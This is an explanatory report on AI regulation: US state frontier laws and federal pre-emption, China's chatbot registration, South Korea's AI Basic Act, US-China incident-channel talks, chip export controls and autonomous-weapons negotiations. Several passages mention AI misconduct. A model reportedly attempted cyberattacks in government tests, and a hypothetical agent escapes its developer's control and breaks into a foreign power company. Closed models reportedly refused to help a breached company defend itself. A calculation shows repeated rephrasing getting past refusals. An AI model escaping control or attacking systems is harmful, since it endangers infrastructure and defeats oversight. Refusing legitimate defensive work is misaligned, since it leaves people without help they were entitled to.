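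New York still requires more than California in some respects. Developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, and disclose who owns them, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That power could matter more than the shorter deadline, because the office can add detail as models change without waiting for the legislature.

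Both laws punish a developer for hiding a risk or breaking its own safety framework, but not for taking a risk it has openly described. The fines are also low for large developers. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year, while the EU can fine up to 3%. The laws are useful mainly because they give outsiders a published promise to check and make it illegal for the developer to break it.

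### Washington tries to override the states

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Many AI companies want Congress to use this power so they can follow one set of rules instead of 50. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from a budget bill.

Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order of December 2025, which appears in the Federal Register (2025), gave federal agencies several tasks:

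- The Justice Department would set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and deny some federal broadband money to the states that had them.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that overrides state ones.
- The FTC would explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

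A president cannot repeal a state law by order. The plan therefore depended on judges, on powers that Congress had already given the agencies, or on states complying to keep their funding. The order also required presidential advisers to draft a law for Congress, but one that would leave in place state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

In March 2026 the White House told Congress that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. That argument applies directly to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but the first two court cases were about other kinds of state law.

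The first concerned a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning AI decisions that unfairly disadvantage a group. xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law compelled discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado’s algorithmic discrimination law*. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes a department official's complaint that such laws infect products with "woke DEI ideology". Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while a court considered whether to suspend it. The state had repealed the law by July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), so the dispute is unlikely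 to settle how far the federal government can go in challenging state AI laws.

In the second case, xAI challenged a Minnesota law that bans AI tools for turning ordinary photos into fake nudes and sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department again took the company's side (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim. The company has appealed.

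States kept legislating while they waited for the courts. Six months after Trump's order, they were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reported that Illinois had just passed its own frontier safety bill.

Only Congress can fully settle the matter. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the suspension could cover all three state frontier laws. The draft would also give CAISI, the federal testing centre, a permanent basis in law.

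A Senate draft went further in September. It would require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block an unsafe model, though the company could challenge the decision in court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators, including the Republican majority leader John Thune, had not published a text and disagreed about who should test the models. The Democrat Amy Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. In October, other Democrats proposed one plan to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers and another to address catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

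Supporters of state laws might accept pre-emption in return for a strong federal law. The legal research group LawAI takes roughly this view of the Great American AI Act. It calls the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but would support passing it only with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The risk is that Congress could suspend state laws first and the federal rules could then turn out to be weak, so the public would lose the disclosures it has now.

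Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that this could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump could still veto a bill he considered too strict.

### China's register of chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship, is the main regulator of public AI services. Its interim measures on generative AI have applied since August 2023. They cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt research, as well as tools that a company uses only internally. A service that could influence public opinion has to register, and in practice that includes any general chatbot:

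1. The company checks its training data, tests the model and writes a security assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the CAC's provincial office, along with its lists of banned keywords and test questions.
3. Officials test the model themselves and pass the file to the national office.
4. The CAC adds the service to a public register. A company that builds a product on someone else's registered model goes through a simpler local procedure.

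Registration is a filing under Chinese law, but it works much like a licence because companies wait for it before they launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

In 2025 China adopted a national standard, based on an earlier technical document, that sets out what the assessment should cover. It lists 31 risks, such as undermining state power, discrimination and breach of privacy. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject.

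Since September 2025, China has required companies to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Companies must put a hidden label in the file's data naming the service that produced it, and add a label that people can see or hear if the content could mislead them. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI. It commits the state to support research, computing power and training data, and to improve ethical rules and monitor risks. The amendments also raised the fines for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan. They did not create a new test for models, so registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China is still the main control before release.

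### Forbidden answers and dangerous abilities

Most of China's binding rules deal with what a chatbot tells its users, which is a separate issue from whether the model has dangerous abilities. A chatbot can discuss banned political history without being able to break into computer systems, and a model that refuses every request about hacking may be good at it once someone removes its safeguards.

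The registration test partly covers misuse, because a company can include requests for malware among the questions the model should refuse. But a 95% refusal rate is weak protection against a persistent attacker. If each rephrased request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The standard also doesn't measure how much the answers that get through would help an attacker.

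Chinese officials have paid more attention to dangerous abilities in voluntary guidance. The second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends safeguards but sets no threshold above which a company must not release a model.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted cyberattacks in the British and American tests. Registration controls the chatbot that Moonshot offers in China, but it does little about a copy of the model that someone abroad has downloaded and altered. The CAC has a power over releases that no American regulator has under an AI law, but so far it has designed its tests around a danger other than cyberattacks.

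### South Korea's light version of a general law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it is a single law covering many uses of AI, with stricter duties for uses that can seriously affect people, such as hiring, lending and medical care. But much of the Korean law promotes the industry, for example by supporting data centres, training data and small companies. South Korea has AI developers to protect, but they are too small to ignore foreign customers and investors.

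The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the act. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label its output. If a model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meets further criteria on technology and risk, its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and send the ministry the results. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative in the country.

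The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it, but it has no general power to approve models before release. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than a large developer might pay one engineer in a month or two. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so that companies could prepare.

These choices reduce costs for Korean start-ups, but they leave the ministry dependent on companies' cooperation. OpenAI or Google could easily afford the fine. A public order to correct a violation would probably worry them more, because banks, hospitals and government offices may not want to buy from a company that defies the regulator.

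### One model under each law

Suppose a California company with $2 billion in revenue uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A week before release, its testers discover that the model can guide an inexperienced hacker through breaking into a hospital's network. No one outside the company has used the model yet.

Under federal law, the company can launch on schedule. It may offer the model to the government for up to 30 days of testing, but doesn't have to. Officials can still apply pressure in other ways. The Commerce Department could use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026, so ignoring a warning would be commercially risky.

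California would require the company to follow its published framework. If the company had committed in the framework to delaying a model with such abilities, an early release would be a violation. Otherwise, it could release the model after publishing its report on it. That report might not mention the hospital test, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and here a human hacker is in charge. The company would have no incident to report either, because nobody has been harmed. New York's law would probably lead to a similar result from January, unless its new office writes stricter rules.

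In China, a company would have to register the same model before offering it to the public. The CAC could reject the registration or ask for better safeguards. But if the model reliably refused to answer the test questions about hacking, it might pass without anyone measuring how much it could help a more determined attacker. A company that used the model only internally would not have to register it.

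South Korea's ministry would learn of the danger if the model met the act's criteria, because the developer would have to assess the risk and submit the results. The ministry could order the company to reduce the risk if the safeguards did not meet the law's requirements. A model trained with half the threshold amount of computing power could be just as dangerous to the hospital, but its developer would not have these duties.

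The Senate draft comes closest to addressing the problem directly, because it would let officials block a model for being dangerous. Officials would first need to agree on how much help with hacking a model can give before they block it.

### Do strict rules drive developers abroad?

Opponents of regulation often argue that developers will move to countries with weaker rules, so the country that regulates loses jobs, tax revenue and influence over the technology, and the dangerous model gets built anyway. Such worries about American competitiveness led the White House to call off a signing ceremony for its testing order in May 2026 and then to shorten the test period, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump explained that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI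 Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026).

There is less evidence that developers leave because of safety rules. The company behind Manus, a Chinese AI agent, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. But it had American investors and wanted foreign customers, and American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI gave it another reason to leave. Its move is therefore weak evidence of how China's registration system affects developers.

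Companies more often stay in a market and delay a product, as some have done in Europe. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat within days. Earlier that spring OpenAI had blocked users in Italy after Italy's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing their data. The company restored access about a month later with new privacy controls.

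Supporters of regulation reply that developers will stay in a large market because leaving would cost them more than complying. Moving their headquarters wouldn't help them much either, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a large developer by its model and revenue, not by where it is based. A company that moved from San Francisco to Texas to avoid a $1 million fine would still want Californian customers, and it would risk losing researchers who didn't want to move.

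Even a medium-sized market can keep AI companies when its rules are light. OpenAI opened an office in Seoul in September 2025, nine months after South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act. According to OpenAI, the country by then had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any other except the United States.

China is an exception to the argument from market size. It has more than a billion internet users, yet OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots there. Censorship rules are one reason, but the American companies also choose to bar Chinese users, partly on security grounds. Market size matters less when the two governments see each other as rivals.

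A developer's threat to leave a country is more credible when a rule applies to research and training instead of sales. A developer that needs a licence to train a model in one country could train it in another and still sell it in the first, unless the law also covers imports. Moving would take time, since most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, but a company planning its next data centre could choose a different country. None of the American, Chinese or Korean laws described here requires a licence for training, so the cases so far are a poor guide to how developers would respond to such a requirement.

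Even a government with a large market also has little power over a developer that earns nothing there. A foreign company that publishes its model's weights for free can ignore a fine in California, and Californians can still download the model.

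## Talks between the United States and China

Nearly all the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and neither government can regulate a company that operates only in the other country. The two governments have therefore discussed AI's dangers directly, first in 2024 and again in 2026. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the exchange planned for November had taken place or that the channel was open. Meanwhile, the United States had tightened the export controls on AI chips that China wants it to relax.

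### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their officials should talk about AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised what they called China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. They issued no joint statement and did not meet again before Biden left office.

The two presidents went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement is not a treaty, and neither side can check whether the other follows it.

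The Lima understanding is also narrow, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If an AI system that watches for missiles wrongly reported an attack and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, but based on the software's mistake. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States made a broader promise to keep humans involved in actions critical to informing and carrying out such a decision. China has not joined that promise.

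### From Beijing to Washington

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. The first summit, in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). Relations over AI were poor at the time. A White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

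The first AI dialogue under Trump took place in New York in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the dialogue was part of wider talks on trade. This made AI safety part of a negotiation that both governments already cared about, but it also meant that either side could trade safety for concessions on other issues, such as tariffs and chips.

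Trump and Xi described their positions on AI differently on 24 September, the day they met at the White House. Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Justice Department. A few hours later Xi, standing next to him, said that AI should always be under human control.

The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

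| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
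| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese texts match almost word for word, so officials probably negotiated them together. The clearest difference is what they call the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government still wrote "AI" the next day.

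Researchers normally use "superintelligence" (SI) to mean a system far more capable than people at almost everything. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" might not cover the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. The White House uses the term for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same thing for now, but an agreement that created duties would need one definition.

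China's separate account of the leaders' conversation went further than the shared text. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The White House's announcement of the dialogue mentions neither joint prevention nor human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but repeated his warning that such talks must not drift towards global governance.

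CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises. Such communications could help with an AI incident too, since soldiers may be the first to notice one.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November and lasted about an hour. Trump and Xi were friendly in public but still disagreed about AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026: *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, 2026: *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

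They also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, and the three issued a joint declaration. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons. In it, the leaders promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but do not mention AI or repeat the Lima understanding.

A day later, Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The joint declaration does not mention such an agreement, so the claim rests on his account. Xi had said in September that AI should always be under human control, but he was speaking about AI in general.

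Bessent's description leaves the scope unclear. In one sentence he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The first phrase could cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might require only that a general approve an operation, after which software could pick every target. Nine days after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

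The Lima understanding covers much less, but it is easier to rely on because both governments wrote it down in similar words. The joint declaration would not settle a disagreement between a Chinese officer and an American one about what their presidents promised in Shenzhen.

### Is the channel working?

On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as a plan. He said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the November talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

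The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later. Officials could count this as the promised exchange, but the hour-long meeting also covered trade and Iran, which left little time for details. Specialists may have met privately, or the channel may already exist in some basic form. But other countries and AI companies cannot plan around it without an announcement.

### What a hotline can do

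News reports often compare the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages are harder to misunderstand and give the reader time to think.

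The link proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent carrier aircraft to help the ship. President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

An AI channel could work similarly. Suppose an American company loses control of an agent during a test, and the agent breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers and might assume that the US government had ordered it. Through the channel, US officials could promptly tell them that it was an accident, which addresses to block and how the agent got in. The technical details would help the Chinese officials stop the attack and check part of the story, so they would not have to take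 all of it on trust.

After Hugging Face was breached in July 2026, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that closed American models had refused to help his team defend itself, so it used an open Chinese model instead. His account suggests that a government whose systems are under attack may need technical help as well as a warning.

The comparison with the Cold War has limits. Armies control nuclear weapons, so a government usually knows when something has gone wrong with one. Private companies run most advanced AI systems, and their governments may not hear about an accident until days later. It is also easier to deny responsibility for a cyberattack than for a missile launch, and a government could use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as the work of a runaway AI agent.

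A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but in February 2023 China's minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to talk regularly before an emergency. The operators of the Moscow link tested it every hour, and routine test messages would be an easy first step for an AI channel too.

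### Four things to settle

The first question is what counts as an incident. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet doesn't define the word. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a model. It requires each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. An AI version could cover any agent that acts outside its developer's control and enters computers in the other country. It would need to cover near misses separately, because governments will be less willing to report an accident that nobody else has noticed.

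Bessent's description suggests that each government would warn the other about its own country's models. That works for models that run on a company's own servers, but not for a model whose weights are public. If a criminal in a third country uses a copy of Kimi K3 to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government may know nothing about it, and the United States would have the information to share. The two governments therefore need to be able to use the channel to ask questions as well as give warnings.

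How quickly one government can warn the other about an AI incident depends mostly on domestic law. The California and New York laws give developers days to report most incidents, while an AI agent can move through a network in minutes. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if critical infrastructure is involved. If the United States wants to warn China on the same day, it will have to require American developers to tell the federal government sooner, or rely on them to do so voluntarily.

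The hardest problem may be that the recipient could misuse a warning. A useful warning might describe a software flaw that an agent exploited, and the recipient's hackers could exploit it too until engineers fix it. American officials already worry about a 2021 Chinese rule that requires companies to report newly found flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. The governments could agree to use warnings only for defence, but neither could verify that the other had complied. It would be more practical to send a short alert at once with the addresses to block, and withhold the details of the flaw until a fix is ready.

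None of this requires the two countries to limit their AI development. At the Security Council in September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for countries to begin with small agreements that all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that create a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alerts, which are easier because both sides can benefit even if they distrust each other.

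### Export controls on AI chips

The chip controls are the main dispute in the background of these talks. The United States introduced them in October 2022 to stop China from using advanced American chips for its armed forces and surveillance, and more broadly to keep a lead in AI. They cover the most powerful chips and many of the machines used to make them.

Since October 2023 the main test for a chip has been its "total processing performance":

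total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Chips that score 4,800 or more generally need a licence for export to China. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. To stay under the limit, Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, which scores about 2,400. But the formula ignores how fast a chip reads from its memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. The H20 reads from its memory faster than the H100 does.

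| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for selling the H20 to China |
| May 2025 | It drops Biden's worldwide system before companies have to comply |
| August 2025 | It allows H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government |
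| January 2026 | A new rule lets officials approve such sales case by case |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres |

By this measure, the H200 is about as powerful as the H100 and more than six times as powerful as the H20. The government offered the H200 eight months after it blocked the H20.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department issued a rule tightening chip controls. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The rule limits their large-scale access to data centres and requires licences for certain chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

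The controls have probably reduced China's supply of computing power, although smuggling has made up some of the loss. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

The effect of the export controls on Chinese models is harder to see. These models have trailed American ones by roughly seven to nine months, a small gap for a country with about a seventh of America's computing power. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rules and that the 2023 rules then covered. Its engineers also found ways to use the chips more efficiently. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls, so its small size does not show that the controls have failed. They may limit how many experiments Chinese companies can run, or how many customers those companies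 can serve, more than they limit the quality of the best Chinese model.

### Do the controls help or hurt the talks?

Supporters argue that the controls help American companies stay far enough ahead to delay a dangerous model for a few months without losing first place. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. But a lead makes the world safer only if somebody uses it to slow down or improve safeguards. A company that is eight months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of its American rivals, so it may be reluctant to slow down.

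The United States could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for safety commitments, since relaxing them was one of Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. So far it has instead asked for a share of the revenue in the H20 and H200 deals, which included no known promise from China about how companies would test or secure their models.

Access to American chips may also be losing value in negotiations. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply of chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right, access to the best American chips will remain valuable to China for some time, but China may concede little in return for second-tier chips.

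Critics argue that the controls make China suspicious of any American proposal about safety. If the United States wants to hold back China's AI industry, Chinese officials have reason to see a limit on dangerous models as another way to do it. Pakistan told the Security Council that measures "pursued in the name of safety" must not become a means of denying technology to others, which suggests that the suspicion is not limited to China.

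Controls can also set off retaliation. In September 2025 the United States extended many of its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. These metals give China leverage because it refined 91% of the world's supply in 2024. Trump then threatened an extra 100% tariff. The two governments suspended these measures after Trump and Xi met that October.

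The record of the talks fits neither argument perfectly. China complained about restrictions in Geneva in 2024 but accepted the nuclear understanding six months later. In 2026 it agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel while the chip controls were in place, and Xi met Trump three days after the latest restrictions. During the Cold War, the United States set up a hotline and signed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union while it and its allies restricted technology exports there for decades.

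Chip controls therefore do not seem to prevent narrow agreements that benefit both sides immediately. They are a bigger obstacle to an agreement limiting how powerful AI models can become, because China would be accepting a limit while it was behind and the United States was trying to keep it behind. China might want the controls relaxed first, while American officials would want proof that China was keeping its promises before giving up their advantage. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

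## The negotiations on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, longer than they have pursued binding international rules on any other use of AI. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026 most participating governments wanted to start negotiating a binding agreement, but Russia and the United States objected, and the CCW's consensus rule lets any member block a decision. The members settled for two more years of drafting, without deciding whether the result will be binding.

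Few other AI rules deal with weapons. The Council of Europe's convention does not cover national defence, for example, and the UN's Global Dialogue is limited to non-military subjects.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, according to UN guidance cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because the pilot picks the target.

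For decades, warships have carried weapons that fit this definition. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service since 1980, can detect an incoming missile, classify it as a threat and shoot at it. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the gun's range of about 1.5 km in five seconds, so a sailor has no time to approve each shot. Few governments want to ban the Phalanx. Its crew decides when to switch it to automatic, and it mostly fires at objects over open sea.

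Suppose an army sends a small drone over a town to hunt for enemy soldiers. Its software picks out someone who seems to be carrying a rifle, and the drone attacks. The operator doesn't know in advance whom it will hit, and the person may be a farmer with a spade or a soldier trying to surrender. Most supporters of a treaty want to stop this kind of weapon, but a definition broad enough to include it also includes the Phalanx.

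Some drones used in Ukraine are partly autonomous. The operator marks a target on a screen, and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres so that it can keep going if jamming cuts the radio link. A person chooses the target, but a software update could let the same drone search for its own.

Governments can also define the problem so narrowly that a ban wouldn't require them to give up any weapons they want. In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The features it listed included killing indiscriminately, learning to act beyond what humans expect and being impossible to stop once launched, and armies have little reason to buy a weapon they can't stop.

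### Twelve years of talks

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) first discussed autonomous weapons informally in May 2014 and later set up a group of government experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the members adopted 11 guiding principles, which affirm that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, because nobody can hold a machine accountable. The principles are not binding and did not require any government to give up a weapon.

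In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, called on governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, as Computer Weekly reported. That November the CCW's members set a weaker goal, asking the experts to write "elements" of an instrument in time for the 2026 Review Conference without deciding whether it would be binding. Many governments complained to the UN that the expert group had made no notable progress, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.

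The group's Dutch chair wrote a draft and revised it during the talks, and the experts adopted a final version in September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, the head of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained that the United States, Russia and their allies had tried to weaken the text.

### Banning some weapons and limiting others

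Most treaty proposals take a two-tier approach, banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The ban would cover any weapon that an army cannot use lawfully, such as one whose effects its user can't predict. The International Committee of the Red Cross would also ban autonomous weapons designed to attack people. Its version would outlaw a drone that targets people in a town but only regulate the Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles.

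The law of armed conflict already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so a ban on only those weapons would add little. Russia argues that existing law is enough. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be new, and it would force some armies to give up weapons they want.

For the regulated weapons, supporters want "meaningful human control". The United States has preferred to speak of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves more to the commander. The ICRC's proposals show what control could require in practice:

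- limits on the kinds of target the weapon may attack
- limits on the area it covers, how long it operates and how many attacks it makes
- use only where civilians are absent, or where the user can keep them away
- a person who supervises the weapon and can stop it in time

The limit on area matters because a commander can only judge a place he knows something about. A drone that flies for half an hour at 60 km/h could strike anywhere within 30 km, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If its software confines it to a 1 km radius, the area is about 3 square kilometres, and the commander can find out who is there.

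The presence of civilians can matter more than the quality of the software. Suppose a drone recognises 99% of soldiers and mistakes 1% of civilians for soldiers. It would endanger no civilians in a trench that held only soldiers, but in a town with ten soldiers and 990 civilians, it would classify about ten soldiers and ten civilians as soldiers.

Requiring a person to approve every attack would not guarantee control. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that an Israeli officer had spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender suggested in Gaza. That is hardly enough time to find out whether the software is wrong. Israel's military said its analysts had to check targets independently. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon under the UN's definition, because a human approves the strike.

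### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee on the subject, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The negotiations would end with a draft protocol, a binding addition to the CCW. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish in one year.

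Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). To get around Russia's veto, the delegates carried on informally.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank. He supports a treaty, but his account gives the wording at each stage:

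1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, all the key words were in square brackets, which mark wording that someone disputes. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
3. During Friday night, the treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol". At about 2 a.m. they were offering to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
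4. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced the first, and the second had disappeared.

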